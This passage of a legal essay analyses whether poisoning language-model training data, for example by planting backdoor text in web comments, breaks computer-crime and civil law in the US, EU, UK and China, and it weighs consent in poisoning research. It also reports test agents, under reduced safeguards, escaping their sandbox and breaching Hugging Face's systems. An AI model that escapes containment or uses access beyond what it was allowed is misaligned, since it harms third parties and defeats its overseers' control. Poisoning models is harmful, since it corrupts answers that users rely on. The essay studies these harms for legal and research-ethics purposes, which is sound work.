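Unlike a virus or an interfering radio signal, which takes effect immediately, poisoned text does nothing until a developer has kept it through filtering and trained a model on it. A defendant would argue that the developer's choices caused any damage. The prosecutor could reply that the defendant was counting on those choices. That reply is more convincing against someone who planted text across hundreds of sites than against someone who published one page and forgot about it.

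### Whether changed weights are damage

Courts have treated the corruption of electronic files as damage, so the damage is easy to identify when an intruder alters a stored dataset. If a crawler instead collects a poisoned comment, the archive contains an accurate copy of what was on the page, and the prosecutor would have to show that the model itself was damaged.

Poisoning arguably causes damage because a model's weights are data on the developer's computer, and the poison makes them less reliable. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a ruling under which damage includes making data less complete or less usable. A medical model that gives false answers about one drug is less usable, even if nobody has noticed the errors.

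The argument against counting poisoning as damage is that every training example changes the weights, as the developer intends. A model pretrained on poisoned text never had a clean set of weights for the poison to impair. If any unwelcome influence counted as damage, anyone who published a web page with a mistake in it would have damaged the models trained on that page, although most would lack the intent needed for a crime.

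A court would probably look for a definite fault before finding damage. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, or makes an agent issue a harmful command, is a strong candidate because the owner can show what the model should have done. A shift of two percentage points in favour of one aircraft maker would be harder to call damage, because the court would have to decide how much the model ought to favour each company.

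The prosecutor would also have to prove that this defendant's text caused the fault, usually without a clean copy of the model for comparison. A single comment about a surgeon might have had no effect on the model. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so a failed poisoning campaign could still lead to a charge, but the case would then depend heavily on the defendant's intent.

### Whose authorisation counts

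Authorisation means permission to enter a computer in the access offence, and permission to cause the damage in the damage offence. Only someone with authority over the damaged computer can give the second kind of permission. A newspaper, for example, can let a reader post a comment, but it can't authorise harm to another company's model.

The defence would point out that the developer copied the page without asking and built a system to learn from whatever it collected. Calo and colleagues make a similar argument about a voice assistant that obeys a command hidden in a television advertisement. The harm comes through voice control, which the owner left open to anyone within earshot.

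In *United States v. Carlson*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a defendant who sent thousands of emails to a single address to disrupt a website, even though email accounts are built to accept messages from strangers. Carlson aimed his messages at his target, however, while the owner of a personal website sends nothing to a developer until the developer's crawler requests a page. No court appears to have decided whether a developer who copies a page accepts the risk of what it contains.

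### Proving intent

The damage offence requires intent to cause damage, so knowing that a crawler might collect a false page isn't enough. In *Carlson*, the court found that the defendant was aware of the damage his emails could cause and was motivated by it. In a poisoning case, the best evidence of intent might be messages in which the defendant explained the plan, or a trial run on a private model.

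The text itself would sometimes be evidence of intent. A strange phrase followed by random characters is useless to human readers, so it is hard to explain except as an attempt to affect a machine. The reader who posted the lie about the surgeon, however, could say that they meant to fool other readers of the newspaper. That might make them liable to the surgeon, but it isn't an intent to damage a computer.

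A good motive is no defence if the person intended the damage. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, as Calo and colleagues summarise it, an internet provider interrupted its customers' file sharing by sending signals to their computers. The court found that a transmission doesn't have to be malicious to violate the Act. The same would apply to a researcher who impaired a company's model to prove that it was vulnerable.

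Free speech protections would make a case about someone's own website even harder. Kilovaty accepts that some manipulation of AI may be protected speech, though he wants to criminalise other forms. A court would probably hesitate to read a hacking law as banning the publication of false statements that a machine might read. Under the law's current wording, someone who publishes poisoned data on their own site still runs some risk of conviction, but much less than someone who breaks into a dataset server.

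### What happens when a test enters someone else's system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and cut them off from the internet, except for one link through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software, got onto the internet and carried out about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in under two days.

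The agents also uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, according to a legal complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The dataset exploited the servers and no model had to train on it, so this was not data poisoning. But the agents gained administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines, and an intruder with that access might be able to alter the training sets stored there.

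Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) if it recklessly disabled safeguards and left a capable model connected to outside networks. However, the section requires intentional access as well as reckless damage, and OpenAI could argue that it meant its agents to stay inside the test. Anthropic would have a stronger argument on this point, because its models entered three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left a test connected to the internet.

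Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. The version of the offence that applied to Morris required him to intend the access but not the damage. The case therefore supports liability for software that runs out of control, but section 1030(a)(5)(A) now requires proof that the damage was intended.

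### The California lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. It brought the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge unlawful business practices. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST seeks no damages but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation.

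OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted autonomously. Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

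The complaint's timeline, as reported in Bot Mutiny, may help LASST. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline the software the agents had compromised, and it resumed the tests two days later. These facts would suggest carelessness, but they would prove knowledge only if someone at OpenAI understood what the agents had done or deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

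Bot Mutiny also reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of introducing a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin and Lotz do not mention this claim, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the access claim. Section 502 defines a contaminant as computer instructions designed, for example, to modify or damage information without its owner's permission, and lists viruses and worms as examples. A dataset that exploits a server might contain such instructions. A false comment about a surgeon almost certainly would not, because it is training text with no instructions for a computer to run.

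The state sued OpenAI separately on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions unfair competition and public nuisance but not section 502. The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants fines of $2,500 per violation and an order making OpenAI give up profits. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

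The breach also appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four organisations are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. All of these claims are still allegations, but they show that a company can be sued for what its test does to other people's systems, even if it never meant the test to leave its own systems.

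The same risk applies to a researcher who uses an AI agent to test whether strangers can alter public datasets. If the agent guesses a password and gets in, wanting to help the dataset's maintainer doesn't give the researcher permission. In a California civil case, the researcher couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues warn that this increases the risk for companies that test agents with weakened safeguards. The order might also draw prosecutors' attention to someone who uses a language model to write and post thousands of poisoned comments, although they would still have to prove every element of the offence.

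## Computer crime law elsewhere, and civil claims

Outside the United States, too, no court appears to have convicted anyone of poisoning a model through a public web page. The laws that might apply all predate the large language models behind today's chatbots, and they define the offense differently. Some protect existing data from alteration, while others punish acts done without permission or depend on how serious the consequences were. The same act could therefore be a crime in one country and probably legal in another.

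### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001. It requires countries that join to create certain offences in their own law, so a prosecutor would charge someone who poisoned training data under a national statute based on it.

Article 4 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, on data interference, covers intentionally damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data "without right". Countries may limit the offence to conduct that causes serious harm. The list doesn't include adding data, and the *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a non-binding guide, defines alteration as the modification of existing data. An intruder who rewrites the captions in a stored dataset alters existing data. Someone who publishes a new page on their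 own website changes nothing on an AI developer's computers, at least until the developer trains a model on the page.

A prosecutor would therefore have to argue, as under American law, that the model's weights are the damaged data. That argument is easier to make for a model already in use than for a newly pretrained one, which never had clean weights.

Article 5, on system interference, covers "inputting" data, but only if the input seriously hinders the functioning of a computer system. The drafters' examples were viruses, denial-of-service attacks and floods of email. A poisoned model usually keeps running, so only a severe fault, such as a backdoor that makes it produce gibberish, might count.

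Article 8, on computer-related fraud, may be a better fit for poisoning for money. It covers anyone who inputs data that causes another person to lose property, and does so with the dishonest intent to gain an economic benefit. Suppose one of the teenagers who taught a lender's model to trust skateboarders had planned to take out a loan and not repay it. The lender would have lost money because of the false data, so nobody would need to decide whether the model was damaged. The article doesn't cover propaganda or vandalism that brings the poisoner no financial gain.

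The Convention leaves the meaning of "without right" largely to national law, but its Explanatory Report explains that sending a file to a system isn't the same as accessing it, and that the owner of a public website consents to visits. Posting a comment is therefore unlikely to count as illegal access.

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) builds on the Convention and sets minimum rules for member states' criminal laws. Article 5, on illegal data interference, lists nearly the same acts as the Convention and also omits adding data. Article 4, on illegal system interference, includes inputting data but again requires serious hindering or interruption. Prosecutors face the same difficulties with a public page under both articles.

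The directive is clearer about permission, defining "without right" as conduct not authorised by the owner or another right holder of the system, or not permitted under national law. The relevant permission for damaging a model is therefore the developer's.

Its illegal access offence applies only to people who get past a security measure. The preamble adds that breaking a website's terms of service should not, on its own, make access a crime. These limits protect a commenter who breaks a newspaper's rules from an access charge, but not from a charge of damaging data. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court left open a similar question about terms of service.

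Member states don't have to punish minor cases, such as those where the damage or risk is insignificant. A single lie about a surgeon would probably have only a minor effect on a model, even if it badly harmed the surgeon.

### The UK offence

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* fits data poisoning better. It applies to anyone who does something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and who intends to cause, or is reckless about causing, harm such as impairing the operation of a program or the reliability of data. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

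The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any impairment happened. Someone who breaks into a server and plants poison in a dataset commits the full offence even if the developer's filters remove every example. The prosecutor therefore doesn't need to compare the poisoned model with a clean one, a requirement that could defeat an American damage charge. The intent also need not concern any particular computer or program, so a poisoner who hopes to corrupt whichever model is trained on the text can't use the lack of a specific target as a defence.

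The prosecution's main difficulty is showing that the act was unauthorised. An act is authorised only if the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who is. People who edit their own websites are responsible for their own servers, so the prosecutor would have to argue that the relevant act took place on the developer's computer and that the poisoner caused it. The Act also covers causing an act to be done.

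The defence would reply that the developer consented by sending a crawler. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), decided under an earlier version of section 3, a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that a company's consent to receive emails doesn't extend to emails sent to disrupt its systems. A developer could similarly argue that it consented to copying ordinary pages but not to copying pages meant as sabotage. But Lennon, like the defendant in the American *Carlson* case, sent his messages to the victim, while a website owner publishes pages that the crawler comes to collect.

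People who publish false pages as a joke, knowing that a model might learn from them, could in theory be guilty through recklessness. The offence also requires them to know that the act is unauthorised, which should protect most of them, because few people would think they need an AI company's permission to write on their own site.

Two related offences could also apply. Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage, including death, injury and disruption of health services. The maximum sentence in the worst cases is life imprisonment, so poisoning a model that reads hospital scans could be a far more serious offence than poisoning a shopping assistant. Section 3A covers supplying an "article" in the belief that someone is likely to use it to commit one of these offences. An article can be electronic data, so this might cover someone who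 gives out ready-made poison for others to post.

A poisoner in Manchester can commit the section 3 offence even if the model is in Texas, and so can a poisoner abroad if the affected computer is in the UK.

### Chinese law

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law covers the destruction of computer information systems. It applies to people who stop a system from running normally by deleting, changing, adding to or interfering with its functions, and to people who delete, change or add to the data that a system stores, processes or transmits. The person must act intentionally and in violation of state regulations, and the consequences must be serious.

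Article 286 refers to adding data, so it matches poisoning more closely than Article 4 of the Budapest Convention does. A 2011 judicial interpretation counts a loss of 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) as serious and a loss of 50,000 yuan as especially serious, which carries at least five years in prison. The loss includes the necessary cost of restoring data and functions, and retraining a large model would cost far more than 50,000 yuan.

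Chinese courts have convicted people for corrupting a system's input while leaving its software alone. In a case from Xi'an that the Supreme People's Court published as guidance in 2018, officials blocked the sampling equipment of an air-quality monitor with cotton yarn to make the air seem cleaner. The court treated the distorted readings as destruction of a computer information system. This reasoning could extend to data poisoning, but the defendants had secretly entered a monitoring station, while someone who poisons data by writing on their own web page hasn't entered or touched anybody else's system.

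Prosecutors have also used the offence to protect an AI model. In 2026 a Beijing court sentenced an algorithm engineer named Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered Wang to pay their employer about 204,000 yuan, according to *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a report by the technology site IT Home. The amount is well above the threshold for especially serious consequences, which helps explain the long sentence. Because Wang was an employee, the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat an outsider.

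China's Ministry of State Security has warned about a hidden trade in AI "poisoning", as the Global Times reporter Guo Yuandan describes in *国际合作必不可少,普通用户也有贡献,治理AI“投毒”需结合多方力量*. An expert Guo interviewed gave the example of a company that publishes fake reviews and paid articles so that chatbots recommend its low-quality food to dieters. The chatbots in this example find the articles through live search, and their weights don't change. Rules against false advertising would probably fit this case better than Article 286.

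The table compares how the four laws might apply to someone who publishes poisoned text on their own public website.

| Law | Conduct | Mental element | Whose permission matters | Likely result for a public page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Articles 4 and 5 | Altering or damaging data; seriously hindering a system | Intent | Left to national law | Weak case, especially for a newly trained model |
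| EU directive, Articles 4 and 5 | Much the same | Intent | The owner or another right holder of the system | Weak case for the same reasons |
| UK, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairment | The person responsible for the computer | Arguable, even if the model is unharmed |
| China, Article 286 | Changing or adding data, or interfering with functions | Intent | The test is state regulations, not only the owner's permission | Arguable if the loss is serious |

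Posting the same text in a newspaper's comment section would change the analysis only slightly, because the newspaper can't consent to damage on the developer's behalf. Posting identical comments on hundreds of unrelated sites, though, might help to prove the poisoner's intent.

### ByteDance's suit against a former intern

The closest reported civil dispute is also Chinese, although it doesn't involve poisoned data. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 and later sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. According to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, the company accused him of tampering with code to disrupt a research project's model training because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Xu (2024)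 reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* that it also sought 20,000 yuan for expenses.

Rumours had put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called these rumours "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*.

ByteDance alleged sabotage by an insider with access to its systems, though Chinese media often call the incident "poisoning". Tian rejects that word. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026), he admits having GPT write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs, and claims to have used it about five times in ten days. He describes this as retaliation, saying the intern had been stopping other people's jobs.

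Former colleagues dispute his account in a document described in 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). They allege that the interference affected two projects over four months, one of which used about a hundred processors. The news site checked the backgrounds of three people who signed the document. The check supports the document's authenticity but doesn't establish which account is correct.

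The court ordered Tian to forfeit all his wages and pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one-sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. Bloomberg saw the ruling, and 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) summarises it. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still under way in October 2026.

ByteDance knew who was responsible, had a contract with him and could examine its own computers for evidence. An AI company that sued an anonymous commenter would initially have no name for the defendant and no contract with them, and it might not be able to prove that the comment had any effect.

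### What a model owner could claim

Breach of contract is the simplest claim where a contract exists. A chatbot user who accepts terms that forbid interference and then submits hundreds of false ratings has broken a promise to the model owner. So has a crowd worker who deliberately writes false examples. But someone who comments under a newspaper article has made promises only to the newspaper. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract only if its terms allow this or are meant to benefit the outsider, and newspapers don't write their comment rules for the benefit of AI companies. Someone who publishes on their own site may not have made any promise that could be enforced.

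A model owner in the United States could instead sue for trespass to chattels, which means interference with movable property, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff. The court reasoned that the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation, and that the distraction caused by their content wasn't an injury to the computers. A model owner would have a better argument than Intel did, since poison changes the model's weights. The owner would still have to persuade a court that weights are the kind of property this claim covers and that worse answers count as damage to them.

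Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, suggest a nuisance claim. They compare a poisoner who drowns out accurate information to a neighbour whose loud stereo drowns out birdsong. The comparison is weak because private nuisance traditionally protects the use of land, and they acknowledge that the fit is imperfect. They also consider fraud, which requires the victim to have justifiably relied on a false statement. A developer that copied billions of pages without reading them would have trouble proving that it relied on any one of them.

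A claim for interference with business usually requires that the defendant knew about the claimant's business relationships and meant to disrupt them. The claim could fit a rival who poisons a chatbot to drive away its customers. It fits less well against someone who poisons the chatbot to promote an aircraft maker and has no particular wish to harm the chatbot's owner.

Chinese unfair competition law may help more against rivals. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of Beijing cases, includes a ruling that a model's structure and parameters are a legally protected competitive interest. The court ordered a company that had copied a rival's cartoon-filter model to pay 1.5 million yuan plus costs. In another case, a ticketing platform sued a man who sold software for grabbing tickets. The court found that the software had raised the platform's costs and made its traffic data less reliable for business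 decisions, but awarded only 20,000 yuan. Together, the rulings would support a claim against a competitor that deliberately corrupted a model, but they offer less help against a private individual with no commercial motive.

A negligence claim fits careless conduct better than deliberate poisoning. If a researcher puts poisoned pages online for a test and forgets to take them down, and a crawler collects them, the model owner would have to show that the researcher owed it a duty of care. Courts in England and the United States rarely impose such a duty on strangers when the loss is purely financial. A claim against a dataset maintainer is more plausible, because the maintainer knows that developers will train on the data. But free datasets usually come with licences that disclaim liability.

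Each of these claims also requires the owner to prove causation, as a prosecutor would have to. This is harder for a company that keeps its training data secret, because it may have to disclose the data if it sues, and it may prefer to accept the loss.

The loss is also hard to measure. The cost of retraining is easy to document, but the defendant could ask whether a cheaper repair would have worked, and whether the company was about to train a new version anyway. Even a successful claim may recover little money, since few individuals could pay for retraining a large model.

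### The owner's right to collect the data

A defendant may also argue that the developer had no right to copy the page. In a third case from the Beijing collection, a court ordered a company to pay 5 million yuan for copying more than 50,000 short videos, along with user comments, from a rival's app. The case shows that collecting data without permission can create liability under laws other than copyright. But the company had republished the videos in its own app, so the case doesn't show that copying for AI training is unlawful.

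This argument would be strongest for a website owner who had told crawlers to stay away. If a crawler ignored the instruction, the owner could argue that the developer caused its own loss. American judges can refuse an injunction to a claimant who has behaved unfairly in the same matter. English courts ask whether rejecting the claim would be a proportionate response to the claimant's own wrongdoing. Neither approach gives people a general right to damage a model because its developer once broke the rules. A commenter on a site that welcomes crawlers would find it especially hard to use somebody else's grievance as a defence.

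### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data, termed "data poisoning" in the Act.

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The Act creates no offence for the poisoner. It doesn't require perfect protection, which no known filter could provide. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, so a lender that developed its own scoring model would have to consider the effect of strangers submitting false examples. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose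 models have a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity, but the wording of that duty doesn't mention data poisoning.

Providers don't yet have to comply with Article 15. Many of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

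The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, warns of penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU AI Act. That maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI. A provider that neglects its duties for high-risk systems faces up to €15 million or 3%.

### Users' claims against the model owner

For a user harmed by a poisoned model, suing the company that runs it will often be easier than finding the poisoner. The terms of use usually warn that answers may be wrong and limit the company's liability, but consumer law restricts such terms. In the UK, for example, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

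Business customers can negotiate better protection. Penningtons Manches Cooper recommends contracts with warranties about data integrity, rights to audit, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear division of liability. A hospital with a suitable warranty could claim against its supplier without proving that the supplier was careless.

Without such a warranty, a user may have to prove negligence. The firm sees a potential negligence risk where an organisation has inadequate controls over its data. The user's case would be strongest if the developer skipped an easy and well-known check, such as comparing downloaded images with published fingerprints. If the poison would have passed every reasonable filter, the developer may not have been negligent. The user must also prove that the false answer caused the harm, which is difficult if a doctor reviewed the answer before acting on it.

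Product liability claims can succeed without proof of carelessness. EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage and loss of data caused by a defective product. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. A company can't reduce its liability merely because a third party, such as a poisoner, contributed to the damage.

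The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad investment advice, or free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble also distinguishes software from information, which isn't a product. A chatbot company might therefore argue that a false medical answer is only information, but that argument would be harder for the maker of a system that reads scans.

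The surgeon in the newspaper example may have the simplest claim, even though she isn't a user. She can bring a libel claim against the reader who posted the lie, because the newspaper's other readers saw it, whether or not a model trained on it. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a libel claim based on a model's output would be harder, since she would have to connect the output to the planted text.

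Suing the chatbot's owner could be harder still. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The surgeon would have a stronger case than the radio host if a patient believed the chatbot and chose someone else, but in many courts she would still need to show that the company was at fault.

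## Why permission follows ownership, and where ownership is not enough

American, European and British computer crime laws all depend, in different ways, on whether someone with authority over a computer permitted what another person did to it. Most people judge research on data poisoning in much the same way. They don't object to a scientist corrupting a model on her own computer, but they would object if she did the same to a chatbot that the public uses. She owns only the first model, and ownership matters here mainly because owners can consent, although they can't consent for everybody.

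### The argument from consent

The argument has four steps:

1. Poisoning a model puts people at risk of harm, such as false answers or the cost of retraining.
2. It is acceptable to impose a risk on people who understand it and agree to it, and usually wrong to impose it on people who don't.
3. The owner of a dataset or model is the person entitled to agree to a risk to it.
4. Poisoning is therefore acceptable with the owner's agreement and wrong without it, even if the experiments are otherwise identical.

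The second step is familiar from law. A boxer who steps into the ring can't sue over an ordinary punch, but a passer-by who takes the same punch can. However, we don't expect people to get permission for every risk they impose. A careful driver slightly endangers every pedestrian on the street, which is acceptable partly because traffic rules keep the danger low and the driver isn't trying to hit anyone. No comparable rules limit a poisoning experiment on a stranger's model, and the researcher is trying to produce the fault.

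The third step relies on the owner's right to destroy what they own. A company may delete its model, so it may also let someone else spoil it. This reasoning covers only the company's own loss.

If the argument is right, good motives alone don't make an experiment acceptable. A researcher could use the same poisoned text for the same reason in two places and have the right to do so in only one.

### One study in four settings

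Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a few hundred reader comments can plant a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish. The table shows four ways to run the study, depending on whether she controls the data and the model.

| Data | Model | What she does | Likely legal position | Who bears a risk without agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | Her own | Adds the comments to a private copy of a web archive and trains a small model on it | No computer crime; copyright and privacy law still apply | Nobody, while the model stays private |
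| Her own | A company's | Publishes the comments on her own website for the company's crawler to collect | Access offence unlikely, damage offence arguable | The company and its users |
| A newspaper's | Her own | Posts the comments on the newspaper's site, then trains her model on the crawled pages | Probable breach of the site's rules; possible liability for damage to other models | The newspaper, its readers, and other developers who use the same pages |
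| A newspaper's | A company's | Posts the comments on the newspaper's site and waits for the company to train on them | Probable breach of the site's rules; the strongest of the four cases for a damage charge | The newspaper, its readers, the company and its users |

When the researcher uses a private copy and her own model, the experiment changes only computers that she or her university controls. She needs a lawful copy, but she doesn't have to own the copyright in every page.

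When a researcher publishes poisoned data on her own website, the damage occurs on somebody else's computer. The company chose to send a crawler, which partly weakens its complaint but not its users', because they had no say in what it crawled. An artist who poisons her own pictures to deter copying also controls only the data, but she has a grievance that the researcher lacks.

A researcher who owns only the model can still affect other developers' models if she posts her comments on the newspaper's site, because a public crawler may copy them for everyone who uses its archive. This case is the easiest to misjudge because she seems to be experimenting on her own property. American prosecutors would struggle to prove that she intended to damage the other developers' models. The UK offence also covers recklessness, so she would be at greater risk there if she knew that her posts were unauthorised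 and that other developers used the archive. She could have avoided the problem by adding the comments to her own downloaded copy of the archive instead.

If she controls neither the data nor the model, nobody has agreed to any part of the experiment. Her intent would also be easy to prove, because she would have written in her research plan that she meant to change the company's model.

### Data rarely has a single owner

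The argument assumes that each dataset has an owner who can agree to the risk, but the law often divides that role. In the earlier example of the false comment about a surgeon, the reader who wrote the comment may own the copyright if it is original enough, while the newspaper controls the page. In Europe, the non-profit that compiled the training set may have a separate right in the collection, and the surgeon may be entitled to have false information about her corrected or erased. English courts have refused to treat information itself as property that a person can steal.

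None of these people can give permission for everything. The reader's copyright, for example, doesn't entitle him to alter the non-profit's files.

Who can permit each act is therefore a better test than who owns the data, and it is the test computer crime laws mostly apply. A company that rents its servers can usually still decide what happens to the model stored on them. An engineer there may have every password but no authority to sabotage the model.

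The same approach works for models. Someone who downloads an open model under a suitable licence can poison that copy without asking its developer, because the original is unchanged. A bank that pays to use a model on its supplier's computers would usually need the supplier's agreement to poison it.

### Permission to copy or edit is not permission to sabotage

Wikipedia's public licence lets anyone copy and alter its text, so a researcher may fill her own copy with falsehoods. But the licence deals with copyright and gives her no right to add falsehoods to the live site.

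Permission to edit Wikipedia is separate, and volunteers offer it so that people can improve the encyclopedia. Wikipedia's policies forbid research projects that harm articles, even temporarily. A researcher who plants a false claim to see how long it survives therefore breaks the site's rules, even if no technical barrier stops her.

This limit also applies to comment forms, feedback buttons and datasets that accept volunteer contributions. A general invitation to contribute is poor evidence of consent to an example that the maintainer would reject if they knew its purpose.

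### People an owner can't speak for

A company could hire a researcher to poison the live version of its own chatbot. The company's consent would settle most of the legal questions between the two, but users would still receive faulty answers. Owning the chatbot wouldn't justify that, just as owning a scanner wouldn't justify a hospital giving patients false results.

The people described in the data also have interests. An experiment that makes a model leak its training records could expose a company's customers. The company can let a researcher test its computers, but it can't waive its customers' rights under data protection law. Using invented records would avoid the problem.

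Permission is hardest to get from people who will download a model later. A researcher who controlled both the data and the model could still endanger others by releasing the model. She might put a warning on the download page, but other developers could copy the model or build on it and leave the warning out. She might also risk criminal liability if she knowingly released a backdoored model without a warning. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider a damage offence possible when an attacker tampers with a model that other people download, and a court might take a similar view of her release.

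The argument therefore needs a stricter third step. Everyone who would bear a serious risk has to agree to it, or the researcher has to protect them from it. Usually only the second is practical, because nobody can find and ask every future user of a chatbot. Owning the data and the model makes this protection much easier, since the owner can keep them on a private computer and delete them after the test.

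### The case for testing without consent

Security researchers have often tested products without being invited. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a team that added harmless code from an online game to ransomware and got it past Cylance, an antivirus program. Two other researchers copied the model behind Proofpoint, an email filter, worked out how to fool the copy, and then got messages past the real filter. That flaw was the first entry in the US National Vulnerability Database for an exploited machine-learning system.

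If researchers always needed the owner's consent, the company with the most to hide could block the test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. They add that without independent research, nobody knows whether the systems already in use are safe. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore includes outside testers who may not have a company's explicit consent. Users bear much of the risk from an untested model, and many would probably want it tested.

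American courts have accepted some research that breaks a company's rules. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to use false profiles to test whether hiring websites discriminated. The court found that this would not be a crime under the CFAA, even though it would violate the sites' terms of service.

A live poisoning test could also measure how well real moderators and commercial developers' filters work, which a private test can't. Graf and colleagues couldn't measure either because they worked from archived pages.

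These are good reasons to let outsiders test AI systems without the owner's permission, but they rarely justify poisoning live training data. The people who fooled Cylance and Proofpoint changed only their own files and messages, so the products worked as before for everyone else. A poisoned model may give other users faulty answers, and the researcher can't withdraw the poisoned data once a crawler has copied it.

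A live test is also likely to be poor science. The company may not train a new model for months, and it usually won't say which comments it kept. If the chatbot behaves normally, the researcher can't tell whether a moderator, a filter or later training stopped the poison. If it misbehaves, she has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

The public-interest case for poisoning data without permission would be stronger if a company refused to fix a dangerous weakness and no safer test could prove that it existed. But researchers can usually demonstrate the weakness on an open model and publish the result. Carlini and colleagues didn't poison anybody's training set, and they still persuaded six dataset maintainers to publish image fingerprints.

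One compromise is to ask whether the owner would have agreed. An amendment proposed in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate*, 2022) would have protected some people who tested smart devices without permission. One ground for protection was a reasonable belief that the person in control would have consented, knowing the circumstances of the test and the reasons for it. Parliament didn't adopt it. Such a rule would seldom excuse live poisoning, because an owner who knew the circumstances would ask why the researcher hadn't used a copy.

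### Contracts and bug bounties

A researcher who owns neither the data nor the model can still get permission. The clearest way is a contract, which can specify the dates of the test, the amount of poison and who must remove it. A contract can cover live training data if the AI company agrees, but only on systems the company controls. If the plan involves a newspaper's comment section, the newspaper has to agree as well, and the AI company still can't consent for its users.

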